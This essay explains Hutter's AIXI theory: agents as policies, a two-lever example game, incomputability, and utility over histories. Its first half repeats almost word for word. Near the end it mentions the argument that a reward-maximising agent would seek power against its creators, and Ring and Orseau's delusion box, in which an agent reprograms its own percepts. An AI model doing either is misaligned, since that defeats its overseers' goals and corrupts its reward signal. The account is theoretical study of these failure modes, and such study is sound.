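# Identifying an agent with its policy in universal artificial intelligence

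## Agents, policies and histories

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of the best possible behaviour for an agent in a world it does not know beforehand. It dates from 2000, when the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined two older theories in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Decision theory specifies what a rational agent should do if it knows the true probabilities of its environment. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction covers prediction without those probabilities, using a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses in which simpler ones get more weight. Hutter built the theory of induction into decision theory to get AIXI, an agent that has a short, exact definition but that no computer can run.

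Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, sorts approaches to intelligence by whether they concern thinking or acting, and by whether their standard is human or rational. Cognitive science studies how humans think, behaviourism and the Turing test concern how humans act, and the laws of thought concern rational thinking. The theory of AIXI concerns rational acting, which his table labels "doing the right thing". An agent in this theory is therefore just its policy, the function that gives an action for every possible record of past events. Two programs that would always act alike count as one agent, even if one reasons and the other looks up its answers.

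The online sequence *AIXI Agent foundations* proposes universal artificial intelligence as the central paradigm for agent foundations, the field that looks for exact accounts of what agents are and how they should reason. Its author wants the informal complaints about AIXI to be made rigorous within the theory, and expects that many of them can be fixed there or never arise in practice.

### The interaction cycle

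In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns a percept. A percept consists of an observation and, in some versions, a reward, which is a number the agent tries to accumulate. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. It is empty before the first cycle, and after t cycles it has the form a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ, with a for actions and e for percepts. The agent needs the full history because an action in cycle 1 may still affect cycle 1,000. Much of reinforcement learning does without the full history by making the Markov assumption that the present state makes the rest of the past irrelevant. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a theory of agents for a vast range of environments cannot rely on that assumption.

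A deterministic policy is a function π from histories to actions, as in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011). A stochastic policy gives a probability π(a | h) for each action a after each history h. A deterministic policy is the special case in which one action has probability 1 after each history. In *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates AIXI and its relatives, Aslanides uses stochastic policies and identifies the agent with its policy.

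An environment, the counterpart of a policy, gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept e, given the history h and the latest action a. This probability can depend on the whole past but not on future actions. The probabilities of all percepts may sum to less than one, in which case they form a semimeasure. If they sum to 0.9, there is a 0.1 chance that no percept comes.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret that remainder as the agent's probability of dying, and their argument turns on what an agent is. A policy accepts only histories that end in a percept. If the percept fails to arrive, the function has no input and the interaction halts, because, in their words, "the agent is just a policy". There is no further agent sitting in the dark and waiting for the next signal. (Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument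 that the shortfall tends to coincide with a chance of death, but the point about the missing input stands either way.)

A policy and an environment together determine how probable each history is. For two cycles,

P(a₁e₁a₂e₂) = π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂),

and every further cycle adds one factor from the policy and one from the environment. Now attach a number u(h), the utility, to each complete history. The value of the policy in that environment is its expected utility,

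V(π, ν) = Σ P(h) · u(h),

with the sum running over all complete histories. In Hutter's original model u is total reward; Wyeth and Hutter admit a much wider class of functions. For endless interactions the sum turns into an integral, and total reward needs discounting to stay finite, but neither complication touches the idea.

If the agent does not know its environment, one gives each candidate environment a prior weight. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* presents a grid with one number for every pair of policy and environment, and uses the weights to average each policy's numbers.

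### The two-lever game

A small game illustrates all of these parts. The agent has two levers, L and R, and pulls one of them in each of two cycles. Each percept is 0 or 1 and is also the reward. In world A, L always gives a reward of 1 and R always gives 0. In world B, the rewards are swapped. The prior weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the utility of a history is the sum of its two rewards.

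With these weights, the two worlds combine into a single environment in which the first pull of L pays with probability 0.6. If it pays, a second pull of L pays with probability 1, since only world A fits that history.

L1 means "pulled L, received 1", and L0, R0 and R1 are defined likewise. A deterministic policy is a table with five rows, one for the empty history and one for each of these four histories. Each row gives the next action, L or R, so there are 2⁵ = 32 such tables.

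| History so far | Steady | Switcher | Odd switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | L | L | L |
| L0 | L | R | R |
| L1 | L | L | L |
| R0 | L | L | R |
| R1 | L | R | L |

Steady always pulls L. It collects 2 in world A and 0 in world B, so its value is 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 0 = 1.2. A stochastic policy that tosses a fair coin before each pull has an even chance of reward on each pull in either world, so its value is 1. The average value over all 32 tables is also 1, because tossing a coin at each row is equivalent to drawing a table at random.

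The switcher stays with a lever that paid and switches away from one that did not. The odd switcher does the same if its first pull was L and the reverse if its first pull was R, but its first pull is never R. Both switchers produce the history L1L1 in world A and L0R1 in world B, so no play of the game can distinguish them. Their values are equal under any prior weights and any utility function on complete histories, because a policy affects value only through the probabilities of those histories, which are the same for both.

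The same holds for every table. The entry in the top row makes two of the other four rows unreachable. Only the first action and the responses to the two possible percepts can affect what the agent does, so there are 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 distinguishable policies. Each comes in four versions that differ only in the rows they never use.

By the definition, though, the two switchers are different agents because they are different functions. A policy fixes what the agent would do after R0 even if the agent never brings R0 about. Given the history R0 as input, the switcher's function returns L and the odd switcher's returns R. A policy that starts with R once in a million plays can reach all five rows, including the ones unused here. The field's theorems allow for unused rows. Wyeth and Hutter remark that a policy which maximises value from the start remains optimal at all later times, except with probability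 zero. For a policy that starts with L, R0 falls under this exception, and a bad entry there does not lower expected utility at the outset.

A third cycle would give the table 21 rows and raise the number of possible tables to 2,097,152. Some of the new rows would be for histories that neither world can produce, such as L being rewarded in the first cycle but not in the second. The table must still include them, because a policy is defined on every history, whichever environments one has in mind.

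### What "the agent" could refer to

Suppose a machine is playing this game and somebody asks which agent it is. There are at least four candidates for an answer.

One reading identifies the agent with the actions it actually takes. Steady and the switcher both pull L twice in world A, so they are the same agent there, although in world B they would act differently after the first pull. A single play shows only two of the table's five rows, so 8 of the 32 possible tables are consistent with the history L1L1.

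The policy is the whole table, including the rows that this play did not use.

A program is a particular piece of code that computes a table. One program for the switcher's table stores the five entries. Another starts with the weights 0.6 and 0.4, updates them by Bayes' rule after the first percept, calculates each lever's chance of paying, and pulls the better one. Running it by hand on all five histories gives exactly the switcher's table. A third program does the same after a thousand idle steps. Because more idle steps can always be added, infinitely many programs compute this table.

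The physical machine that runs the program comes last. Two laptops with identical software are two different machines. A machine has a location and a power supply, and somebody can unplug it or overwrite its memory. It may also break, after which its actions no longer match its code.

The policy view identifies an agent with the table that maps histories to actions. This table contains more information than the agent's record of actions, but less than its code. The theory treats the stored table, the Bayesian calculation, and a person who pulls levers by following the table on a card as the same agent. In machine learning, "policy" sometimes means a single component, such as a network that suggests moves to a search procedure. Here it means the entire relation between history and action, regardless of how much search is used to choose the action.

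Most policies have no program that computes them, because over unlimited cycles there are uncountably many functions from histories to actions but only countably many programs. AIXI's policy is one of these. Some programs also fail to define a complete policy, because on some history they run forever without producing an action. And because of the halting problem, no general method can decide whether two programs compute the same policy. So the theory defines "same agent" precisely, but nobody can always apply the definition by reading code. I would not count this as a defect in the definition, but it does make it less useful to an engineer.

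## Agents, policies and histories

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would act in an environment it does not know beforehand. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which combined decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's older theory of induction. Decision theory specifies what a rational agent should do if it has the true probabilities of its environment. Solomonoff's theory covers prediction without those probabilities, using a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses in which simpler hypotheses get more weight. Hutter replaced the true probabilities in decision theory with Solomonoff's mixture. The resulting agent, AIXI, has a short and exact definition, but no computer can run it.

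Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, sorts approaches to intelligence by whether they concern thinking or acting, and by whether their standard is human or rational. Cognitive science concerns how humans think, behaviourism and the Turing test concern how humans act, and the laws of thought concern rational thinking. The theory of AIXI concerns rational acting, which his table labels "doing the right thing". An agent in this theory is therefore just its policy, the function that gives an action for every possible record of past events. Two programs that would always act alike count as one agent, even if one reasons and the other looks up its answers.

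The online sequence *AIXI Agent foundations* proposes universal artificial intelligence as the central paradigm for agent foundations, the field that looks for exact accounts of what agents are and how they should reason. Its author wants to make the informal complaints about AIXI rigorous inside the theory, and expects that many of them can be fixed there or never arise in practice.

### The interaction cycle

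In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept. The percept consists of an observation and, in some versions, a reward, which is a number the agent tries to accumulate. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. It is empty before the first cycle, and after t cycles it has the form a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ, with a for actions and e for percepts. The history includes every cycle because an action in cycle 1 may still affect what happens in cycle 1,000. Much of reinforcement learning uses less than the full history, on the Markov assumption that the present state makes the rest of the past irrelevant. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a theory of agents for a vast range of environments cannot rely on that assumption.

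A deterministic policy is a function π from histories to actions, as in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011). A stochastic policy gives a probability π(a | h) for each action a after each history h, so a deterministic policy is the special case in which one action has probability 1 after each history. In *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates AIXI and related agents, Aslanides starts with stochastic policies and identifies an agent with its policy.

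An environment is a rule ν(e | h, a) that gives the probability of each percept e, given the history h and the latest action a. These probabilities can depend on the whole past but not on future actions. They may sum to less than one, in which case they form a semimeasure. If they sum to 0.9, there is a 0.1 chance that no percept comes.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret that remainder as the agent's probability of dying, and their argument turns on what an agent is. A policy accepts only histories that end in a percept. If the percept fails to arrive, the function has no input and the interaction halts, because, in their words, "the agent is just a policy". There is no further agent sitting in the dark and waiting for the next signal. (Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to coincide with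 a chance of death, but the point about the missing input stands either way.)

A policy and an environment together determine how probable each history is. For two cycles,

P(a₁e₁a₂e₂) = π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂),

and every further cycle adds one factor from the policy and one from the environment. Now attach a number u(h), the utility, to each complete history. The value of the policy in that environment is its expected utility,

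V(π, ν) = Σ P(h) · u(h),

with the sum running over all complete histories. In the original model of Hutter, u is total reward; Wyeth and Hutter admit a much wider class of functions. For endless interactions the sum turns into an integral, and total reward needs discounting to stay finite, but neither complication touches the idea.

If the agent does not know its environment, one gives each candidate environment a prior weight. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* presents this as a grid with one number for every pair of policy and environment, then uses the weights to average each policy's numbers.

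### The two-lever game

A small game has all of these parts. The agent faces two levers, L and R, and pulls one of them in each of two cycles. Each percept is 0 or 1 and is also the reward. In world A, L always gives 1 and R always gives 0. In world B, the rewards are swapped. The prior weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the utility of a history is the sum of its two rewards.

With these weights, the two worlds combine into a single environment in which a first pull of L pays with probability 0.6. If that pull pays, a second pull of L pays with probability 1, since only world A fits that history.

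L1 means "pulled L, received 1", and L0, R0 and R1 are read the same way. A deterministic policy is a table with five rows, one for the empty history and one for each of these four. Every row holds either L or R, so there are 2⁵ = 32 tables. Here are three of them.

| History so far | Steady | Switcher | Odd switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | L | L | L |
| L0 | L | R | R |
| L1 | L | L | L |
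| R0 | L | L | R |
| R1 | L | R | L |

Steady always pulls L. It collects 2 in world A and 0 in world B, so its value is 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 0 = 1.2. A stochastic policy that tosses a fair coin before each pull has a value of 1, because each pull has an even chance of giving a reward in either world. The average value over all 32 tables is also 1, because tossing a coin at each row is equivalent to choosing a table at random.

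The switcher stays with a lever that gave a reward and leaves one that did not. The odd switcher does the same if its first pull was L and the reverse if its first pull was R, but its first pull is never R. Both switchers produce the history L1L1 in world A and L0R1 in world B, so they cannot be told apart by playing the game. Their values are also equal under any prior weights and any utility function on complete histories, because value depends on the policy only through the probabilities of those histories.

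The entry in the top row of any table makes two of the other four rows unreachable. Only the first action and the responses to the two possible percepts can affect the agent's behaviour, so there are 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 distinguishable policies. Each comes in four versions that differ only in the rows they never use.

By the definition, though, the two switchers are different agents because they are different functions. A policy fixes what the agent would do after R0 even if the agent never brings R0 about. Given the history R0 as input, the switcher's function returns L and the odd switcher's returns R. A policy that starts with R even once in a million plays can reach all five rows, including those that otherwise go unused. Wyeth and Hutter remark that a policy which maximises value from the start remains optimal at all later times, except with probability zero. For a policy that starts with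 L, R0 falls under this exception, so a bad entry there does not lower the policy's expected utility at the start.

A third cycle would increase the table to 21 rows and the number of possible tables to 2,097,152. Some of the new rows would be for histories that neither world can produce, such as L giving a reward in the first cycle and none in the second. The table would still include them because a policy covers every history, regardless of which environments one has in mind.

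### What "the agent" could refer to

Suppose a machine is playing this game and somebody asks which agent it is. There are at least four candidates for an answer.

One reading identifies the agent with the actions it actually takes. Steady and the switcher are then the same agent in world A, where both pull L twice, although in world B they would act differently after the first pull. A single play shows only two of the five rows, so after someone has watched L1L1, 8 of the 32 tables are still possible.

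The policy is the whole table, including the rows that this play did not use.

A program is a particular piece of code that computes a policy. One program for the switcher's table stores the five entries. Another starts with the weights 0.6 and 0.4, updates them by Bayes' rule after the first percept, calculates the chance that each lever will give a reward, and pulls the better one. Running it by hand on all five histories gives exactly the switcher's table. A third program does the same after a thousand idle steps, and since more idle steps can always be added, infinitely many programs compute this table.

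The last item is the physical machine that runs the program. Two laptops with identical software are separate machines. A machine has a location and a power supply, and somebody can unplug it or overwrite its memory. It can also break, after which its actions no longer match its code.

The policy view identifies an agent with the table that maps histories to actions, which contains more than a record of the agent's actions and less than the agent's code. The stored table and the Bayesian calculation are therefore the same agent, and so, as far as the theory goes, is a person who pulls levers by following the table on a card. "Policy" here means the entire relation between history and action, however much search is used to choose the action. In machine learning, the word sometimes means a single component, such as a network that suggests moves to a search procedure.

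Most policies have no program, because over unlimited cycles there are uncountably many functions from histories to actions but only countably many programs. AIXI is one such policy. Some programs also do not define a complete policy, because on some history they run forever without producing an action. The theory counts two programs as the same agent if they compute the same policy. This criterion is precise, but no general method can decide from the code whether two programs meet it, a problem related to the halting problem.

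### Why the theory takes the policy

In his 2000 paper, Hutter first describes an agent as a cybernetic system with an internal state, which it updates after each input, and adds that it operates according to some function p. The mathematics then leaves out the internal state. This loses nothing if each new state depends only on the previous state and the latest exchange, because the current state then depends only on the starting state and the history. Since the starting state is fixed and the agent chooses its action based on its current state, the next action is a function of the history alone. If the agent uses internal randomness, the history instead determines a probability for each action. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a later exposition of the theory, uses the letter p for both the policy and the agent.

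Identifying an agent with its policy avoids the need to define what a belief or a plan is in an arbitrary machine. There is no agreed definition of either, and the formula for value does not require one, because π enters it only as probabilities of actions.

Identifying an agent with its policy also makes the theorems independent of how the agent is built. A result about a policy holds for every program that computes it, including programs that nobody has written yet. Martin and colleagues give this as a motive for their work, since people who want to control generally intelligent agents may have to reason about them without a full specification of their design. But they caution that the agents in their theorems are incomputable, and that the computable ones people eventually build may behave differently. Extending a result to a program that only approximates the policy requires a separate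 argument.

When optimising over policies, "the best agent" is the policy with the highest average in the grid, which has 32 rows and two columns in the two-lever game. A search over programs would end in a tie between infinitely many of them, because every program that implements the best policy scores the same. The definition of value does not separate these programs unless it also penalises computing time.

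These reasons show that the policy is enough for one kind of question, not that an agent is its policy. Someone with other questions can define an agent differently. A comment on the LessWrong post *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility* defines an agent as an initial state of a machine, regarded as a program. Utility then depends on the whole history of the machine's states, including histories in which the state changes in ways the machine's rules do not permit. Under this definition, the stored table and the Bayesian calculation are two agents, and their utilities can differ because the utility function applies to the machine's internal states.

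The policy view is safe when the agent's internal workings make no difference to what the environment does. That condition can fail for an embedded agent, one that is part of its own environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to make precise, and to prove, the failures that critics commonly attribute to AIXI as a model of such agents. The condition holds in the two-lever game because the levers respond only to pulls. It could fail if a casino owner read the player's code before deciding which lever would pay. The stored table and the Bayesian calculation could then win different amounts, even though all five of their rows agree.

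## AIXI, the agent defined as the best policy

If an environment responds only to actions, a theorist can define an ideal agent as the policy with the highest value. Hutter defined AIXI this way in 2000 and again in a 2005 book. AIXI's distinctive feature is the environment for which its policy has to be best.

### From a known environment to the universal prior

If the environment is deterministic and fully known, each policy produces a single history. The best policy is the one whose history has the largest total reward over a fixed number of cycles. If actions, percepts and cycles are all finite in number, a computer can find this policy by trying every possible behaviour. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls this unremarkable, because assuming a completely known environment "has trivialized everything".

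If the environment is random with known probabilities μ, the total varies from play to play, so the definition uses its expectation:

π*(μ) = argmax over π of V(π, μ),

where "argmax" means the policy at which V is largest. Hutter calls this agent AIμ. Aslanides remarks that it is simply the optimal policy for μ, and gives it a separate name only to have a benchmark for agents that must learn. The probabilities in μ may represent real randomness in the environment. They may also represent someone's ignorance about which deterministic environment is the true one. Hutter notes in his 2000 paper that the interpretation makes no difference to what follows.

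The same definition therefore also covers an unknown environment. The candidate environments ν combine into a weighted mixture ξ, as worlds A and B did in the two-lever game:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a).

Here w(ν | h) is the weight of ν after a Bayesian update on the history h. A policy's value in the mixture is the average of its values in the candidates, weighted by the prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, which makes it the Bayes-optimal agent for the chosen prior.

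Hutter's prior covers every environment that a program can compute. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), which is the chance of writing exactly that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times its weight. Random environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones. (Program lengths depend somewhat on the reference machine, the universal computer for which the programs are written.)

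The argument for this prior comes from Solomonoff's work on prediction. If a computable distribution μ generates a sequence of bits, ξ and μ may assign different probabilities to the next bit at each step. The expected sum of the squares of these differences over the infinite sequence is at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ), up to a constant, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. Since the sum is finite, the differences must shrink to zero, so ξ can be used in place of μ when μ is unknown.

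This guarantee is weaker for agents that act. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that no active agent can have a bound on its losses like the one for prediction. Unlike a wrong prediction, which leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged, a wrong action may close off rewards permanently. Other agents can therefore do better than AIXI in some environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior.

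### Choosing a whole policy or one action at a time

Hutter gives the definition in two forms. The functional form chooses a whole policy:

AIXI = argmax over π of Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(π, q), with the sum over all environment programs q.

Hutter states the definition for an agent that already has a history. The calculation keeps only the programs that would have produced the same percepts and the policies that would have taken the same actions, and it counts only future rewards. The agent then takes the next action of the best remaining policy.

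The iterative form chooses the action for the current cycle k directly. With m as the last cycle,

aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₖ…eₘ | h, aₖ…aₘ).

Each sum runs over the possible percepts of one cycle, and each maximum over the possible actions of the next. The sums and maxima have to alternate in chronological order because an action can depend on earlier percepts but not on later ones. Computer scientists call this calculation expectimax.

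The two-lever game is small enough to solve both ways. The functional form requires calculating the value of each of the eight distinguishable policies. In the table below, "stay" means pulling the same lever again.

| First pull | After a reward | After no reward | Total in world A | Total in world B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | switch | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| R | stay | switch | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
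| L | stay | stay | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| L | switch | switch | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| R | switch | switch | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| R | stay | stay | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| L | switch | stay | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| R | switch | stay | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The best policy, in the first row, is the switcher from the previous section. It has the highest average, although it collects less in world B than a policy that always pulls R.

The iterative form starts with the last pull. The first percept always reveals which world the agent is in, so the best second pull is certain to give a reward of 1. A first pull of L is then worth 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and a first pull of R is worth 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The calculation returns L for the first pull and the switcher's entries for the second.

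Hutter proves the agreement for two cycles in his 2000 paper, and the general proof has the same structure. It relies on the identity

max over f of Σ g(x, f(x)) = Σ max over y of g(x, y),

where both sums run over x. Here x is a percept, y is an action, and f is a plan that assigns one action to each percept. Because a plan can assign a different action to every percept, finding the best plan gives the same result as finding the best action for each percept separately.

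Adding a third lever, S, shows how the formula handles exploration. Suppose that S always gives a reward of 0.65 and no information about the world. On the first pull alone, S is better than L, which has an expected reward of 0.6. But pulling S twice gives a total of only 1.3, while starting with L gives an expected total of 1.6 because the first percept makes the second reward certain. The best policy therefore pulls L first, although the definition contains no rule about exploration.

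### What the agreement requires

The maxima in the iterative form assume that the agent will control its later actions. If someone else makes the second pull and always chooses S, starting with L is worth 0.6 + 0.65 = 1.25 and starting with S is worth 1.3, so S is the better first pull. The iterative formula would still return L because it values each first pull as if the best second pull will follow. The functional form makes the same assumption unless one removes the policies the agent cannot carry out.

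The horizon, which is how far ahead the agent looks, also matters. If the last cycle m is fixed, the actions chosen cycle by cycle form the policy that was best at the start. This can fail if the horizon moves. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 − 1/t if the agent first takes it in cycle t, and all other rewards are zero. Consider an agent that always maximises the sum of its next two rewards. In cycle 2, it can get 1/2 now or 2/3 by waiting one cycle, so it waits. In cycle 3, the choice is between 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits again. It never receives any reward, although in every cycle it plans to take action 1 in the next one. Both of Hutter's forms produce this behaviour if they use the same moving horizon, but the behaviour does not follow any single plan that the agent made.

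(Wyeth and Hutter use the example to show that a best policy need not exist. Over an endless lifetime, taking action 1 one cycle later is always better, and never taking it is worst of all. They therefore require a form of continuity from the utility function.)

Discounting can cause a similar conflict. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is d cycles away might count for 1/(1 + d) of its size. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 1 in cycle 3 or 1.5 in cycle 4. In cycle 1 these are worth about 0.33 and 0.375, so the agent plans to wait for the larger reward. In cycle 3 they are worth 1 and 0.75, so it takes the smaller one. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports that hyperbolic discounting made a simulated agent procrastinate. Geometric discounting multiplies a reward by the same factor for each cycle of delay, so the ranking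 of two future rewards does not change as they come closer. One can treat an agent with this kind of consistent discounting as a single policy chosen at the start.

### A formula that no machine can carry out

AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value. Like "the largest prime below 1,000", which specifies the number 997, this definition does not include a method for finding what it specifies. Any process with the same outputs as the policy would satisfy the definition.

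No computable process produces AIXI's outputs. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by contradiction for every choice of universal machine. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's policy. An environment could then run the program and compare its outputs with the agent's actions, giving a reward of 0 as long as they match and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the first mismatch. This environment is computable, so the universal prior gives it some positive weight w. AIXI would always match the program and so would never receive a reward. Over time, the mixture's predictions for AIXI's own course of action would become accurate, and the value of continuing would fall below w. The value of deviating would remain at least w, because the environment fits every percept so far and has lost no weight. The best policy would therefore deviate at some point, which contradicts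 the assumption that the program computes it.

Leike and Hutter note that for one fixed lifetime, only finitely many policies differ within that lifetime. The best of them therefore fits in a finite table, and some ordinary program contains that table. However, no program can take an arbitrary lifetime as input and return the right table. For a lifetime of a million cycles, a machine could in principle act exactly as AIXI does by looking up each action in the table. On the policy view, this machine would be AIXI for that lifetime, even though it would not weigh hypotheses as the formula specifies.

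AIXI can be approximated only in a weak sense. Its actions would be limit-computable if a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody may know when it has. Leike and Hutter found that the standard version with an endless, discounted future does not in general meet this condition, although Hutter had said in 2012 that AIXI did. They recover limit computability by changing the definition of value and accepting any policy whose value is within a small margin of the best. The result is a different specification from the original AIXI, as is Hutter's computable variant AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of programs.

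One reason for the margin is that policies can tie. If worlds A and B have equal weights, starting with L and starting with R are both worth 1.5, and the definition allows either. "AIXI" therefore refers to a set of policies until someone fixes a rule for ties. Hutter suggests taking the first policy in alphabetical order, and Leike and Hutter consider any rule acceptable. But applying the rule requires knowing that there is a tie, and approximating two values ever more closely cannot establish that they are exactly equal.

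The switcher also ties with the odd switcher, which differs from it only in rows that neither uses. Leike and Hutter's definition separates them because it requires an optimal policy to have the highest possible value after every history, including histories that the policy never produces. After R0 the world must be A, where L gives a reward and R does not. The odd switcher pulls R after R0, so it is not optimal under this definition.

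### Where the prior and the utility belong

The switcher's complete policy is a table of five letters. It does not contain the weight 0.6, any rewards, or any reference to worlds A and B. It is still the Bayes-optimal agent for this game, because Bayes-optimality is a relation between a policy, a prior and a utility function. A table can satisfy that relation without containing the prior or the utility function.

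The table does not even determine which prior the theorist used. If world A has weight w, the policy that starts with L and switches when necessary is worth 1 + w, and the corresponding policy that starts with R is worth 2 − w. The first policy is therefore best for every w above one half, so weights of 0.6 and 0.9 give the same five letters.

Wyeth and Hutter define AIXI as the policy that maximises a value V. They attach the utility function and the mixture, which incorporates the prior, to V as subscripts. The theorist chooses both and then compares policies by their value. If the theorist swaps the weights of worlds A and B, the best table starts with R. The swap selects a different policy, so it would be misleading to describe it as the same agent changing its beliefs.

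An extreme example is the "dogmatic prior" of Leike and Hutter, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts. This prior gives a large weight to environments in which any deviation from an arbitrarily chosen computable policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. If the chosen policy yields enough reward that deviating has a lower expected reward, the best policy under this prior is to follow it. An observer who saw only the behaviour might think that the agent was following a fixed routine, even though the behaviour is optimal under the prior.

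The definition of value can also change which policy is best. The universal mixture is a semimeasure, so it allows for environments that stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter consider one in which action α gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while action β gives a small reward followed by zeros forever. The standard infinite-horizon definition counts only rewards in histories that never end, which makes β the better action. A recursive definition counts each reward when it arrives, which makes α better. The two definitions agree in environments that never end.

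### AIXI as a model of planning and learning

Many descriptions of AIXI present it as carrying out a process. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes an agent that maintains a mixture of hypotheses, updates it on new data and plans by expectimax. In his 2012 overview, Hutter writes that AIXI plans over its entire life using a deep tree search, learns by eliminating programs that no longer fit the history, and stores the whole history in a perfect memory. He regards the short programs that remain as its knowledge. On this reading, AIXI is an idealised thinker with unlimited computing power, and its policy is the result of its thinking.

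This reading has support. The parts of the formula correspond closely to prediction, learning and planning, and engineers have used them as a blueprint. Hutter cites MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation that combines a predictor from data compression with a search through possible futures. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. The formula also shows why an output is chosen, which a table does not. For example, the switcher changes levers after L0 because the missing reward shows that the world is B, but the five letters don't include that reason.

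AIXI's definition does not specify a single process for choosing actions. The functional form suggests comparing complete policies, and the iterative form suggests working backwards through a tree of actions and percepts. These procedures are quite different, but by Hutter's equivalence theorem they give the same actions. If the formula described how AIXI deliberates, AIXI would have to deliberate in two incompatible ways, neither of which any machine could carry out.

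Other designs aim for the same performance without planning in this way. Self-AIXI, which *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* also discusses, predicts its own future behaviour using a weighted mixture of policies instead of searching over all future action sequences. Under suitable assumptions, it converges to the same optimal value as AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes an agent that applies Bayesian inference to predictors of future reward rather than to models of the environment. A value function defined on policies cannot capture these differences, though they matter to anyone building an agent.

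Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm" in the same overview that describes its tree search. The language of planning and learning is best read as explaining why the policy is good and how one might approximate it. Some of it can also be restated in terms of behaviour. For example, saying that the switcher learns means that its second pull depends on its first percept in a way that raises its expected reward, which one can check from the table. Claims about stored models or a search through futures can be true only of a particular program, and AIXI has no program.

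## Utility functions over histories

AIXI's utility function is a sum of rewards, which the environment supplies along with observations in the agent's percepts. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that such a sum can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. Wyeth and Hutter point out that results about this hypothesis typically rely on Markov assumptions, which a universal agent cannot make. They want a theory that admits almost any utility function, partly for safety reasons. An agent that maximises reward would arguably seek power even against its creators' interests, whatever form of reward they chose, so a designer may prefer to specify the utility function directly.

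Theorists have proposed defining an agent's utility function over percepts, whole histories, programs that could be running the world, or states of a learned model. The function's input limits what the agent can have preferences about, because two outcomes that give the function the same input get the same utility.

### Utility over percepts

de Blanc (2018), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, defines utility on infinite sequences of percepts. He calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in his paper. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends, and not about the family and friends.

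His theorem applies to utility functions that are "computably unbounded from above". This means that a program can read the beginning of a percept sequence and compute a guaranteed minimum utility for the whole sequence, and that these minimums can be arbitrarily high. The prior must give positive weight to every computable environment, and a program must be able to compute a positive lower bound for each weight. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the utility function is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

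The proof relies on environments whose utilities grow faster than their weights shrink. For any number n, a program can search for a string of percepts with a guaranteed utility of at least n. An environment can therefore compute an enormous number, run the search, and send the resulting percepts regardless of what the agent does. The largest output among those of the first j programs that halt exceeds any given computable function of j for infinitely many j, while the weights shrink no faster than some computable function. Infinitely many environments therefore have a utility at least as large as the reciprocal of their weight, and each adds at least 1 to the expected utility. Since these environments ignore the agent's actions, this holds for every policy.

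De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. The simplest is to use a bounded utility function, as AIXI does when it discounts bounded rewards. One could also shrink the class of environments, use an uncomputable utility function, or define the function on something other than percepts.

### The delusion box

Even a bounded utility function can favour an agent that takes control of its own percepts. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box". Every observation from an inner environment passes through the box before reaching the agent. Each action consists of an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program that the box runs on the observation. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can program it to output anything. The inner environment has no access to that program.

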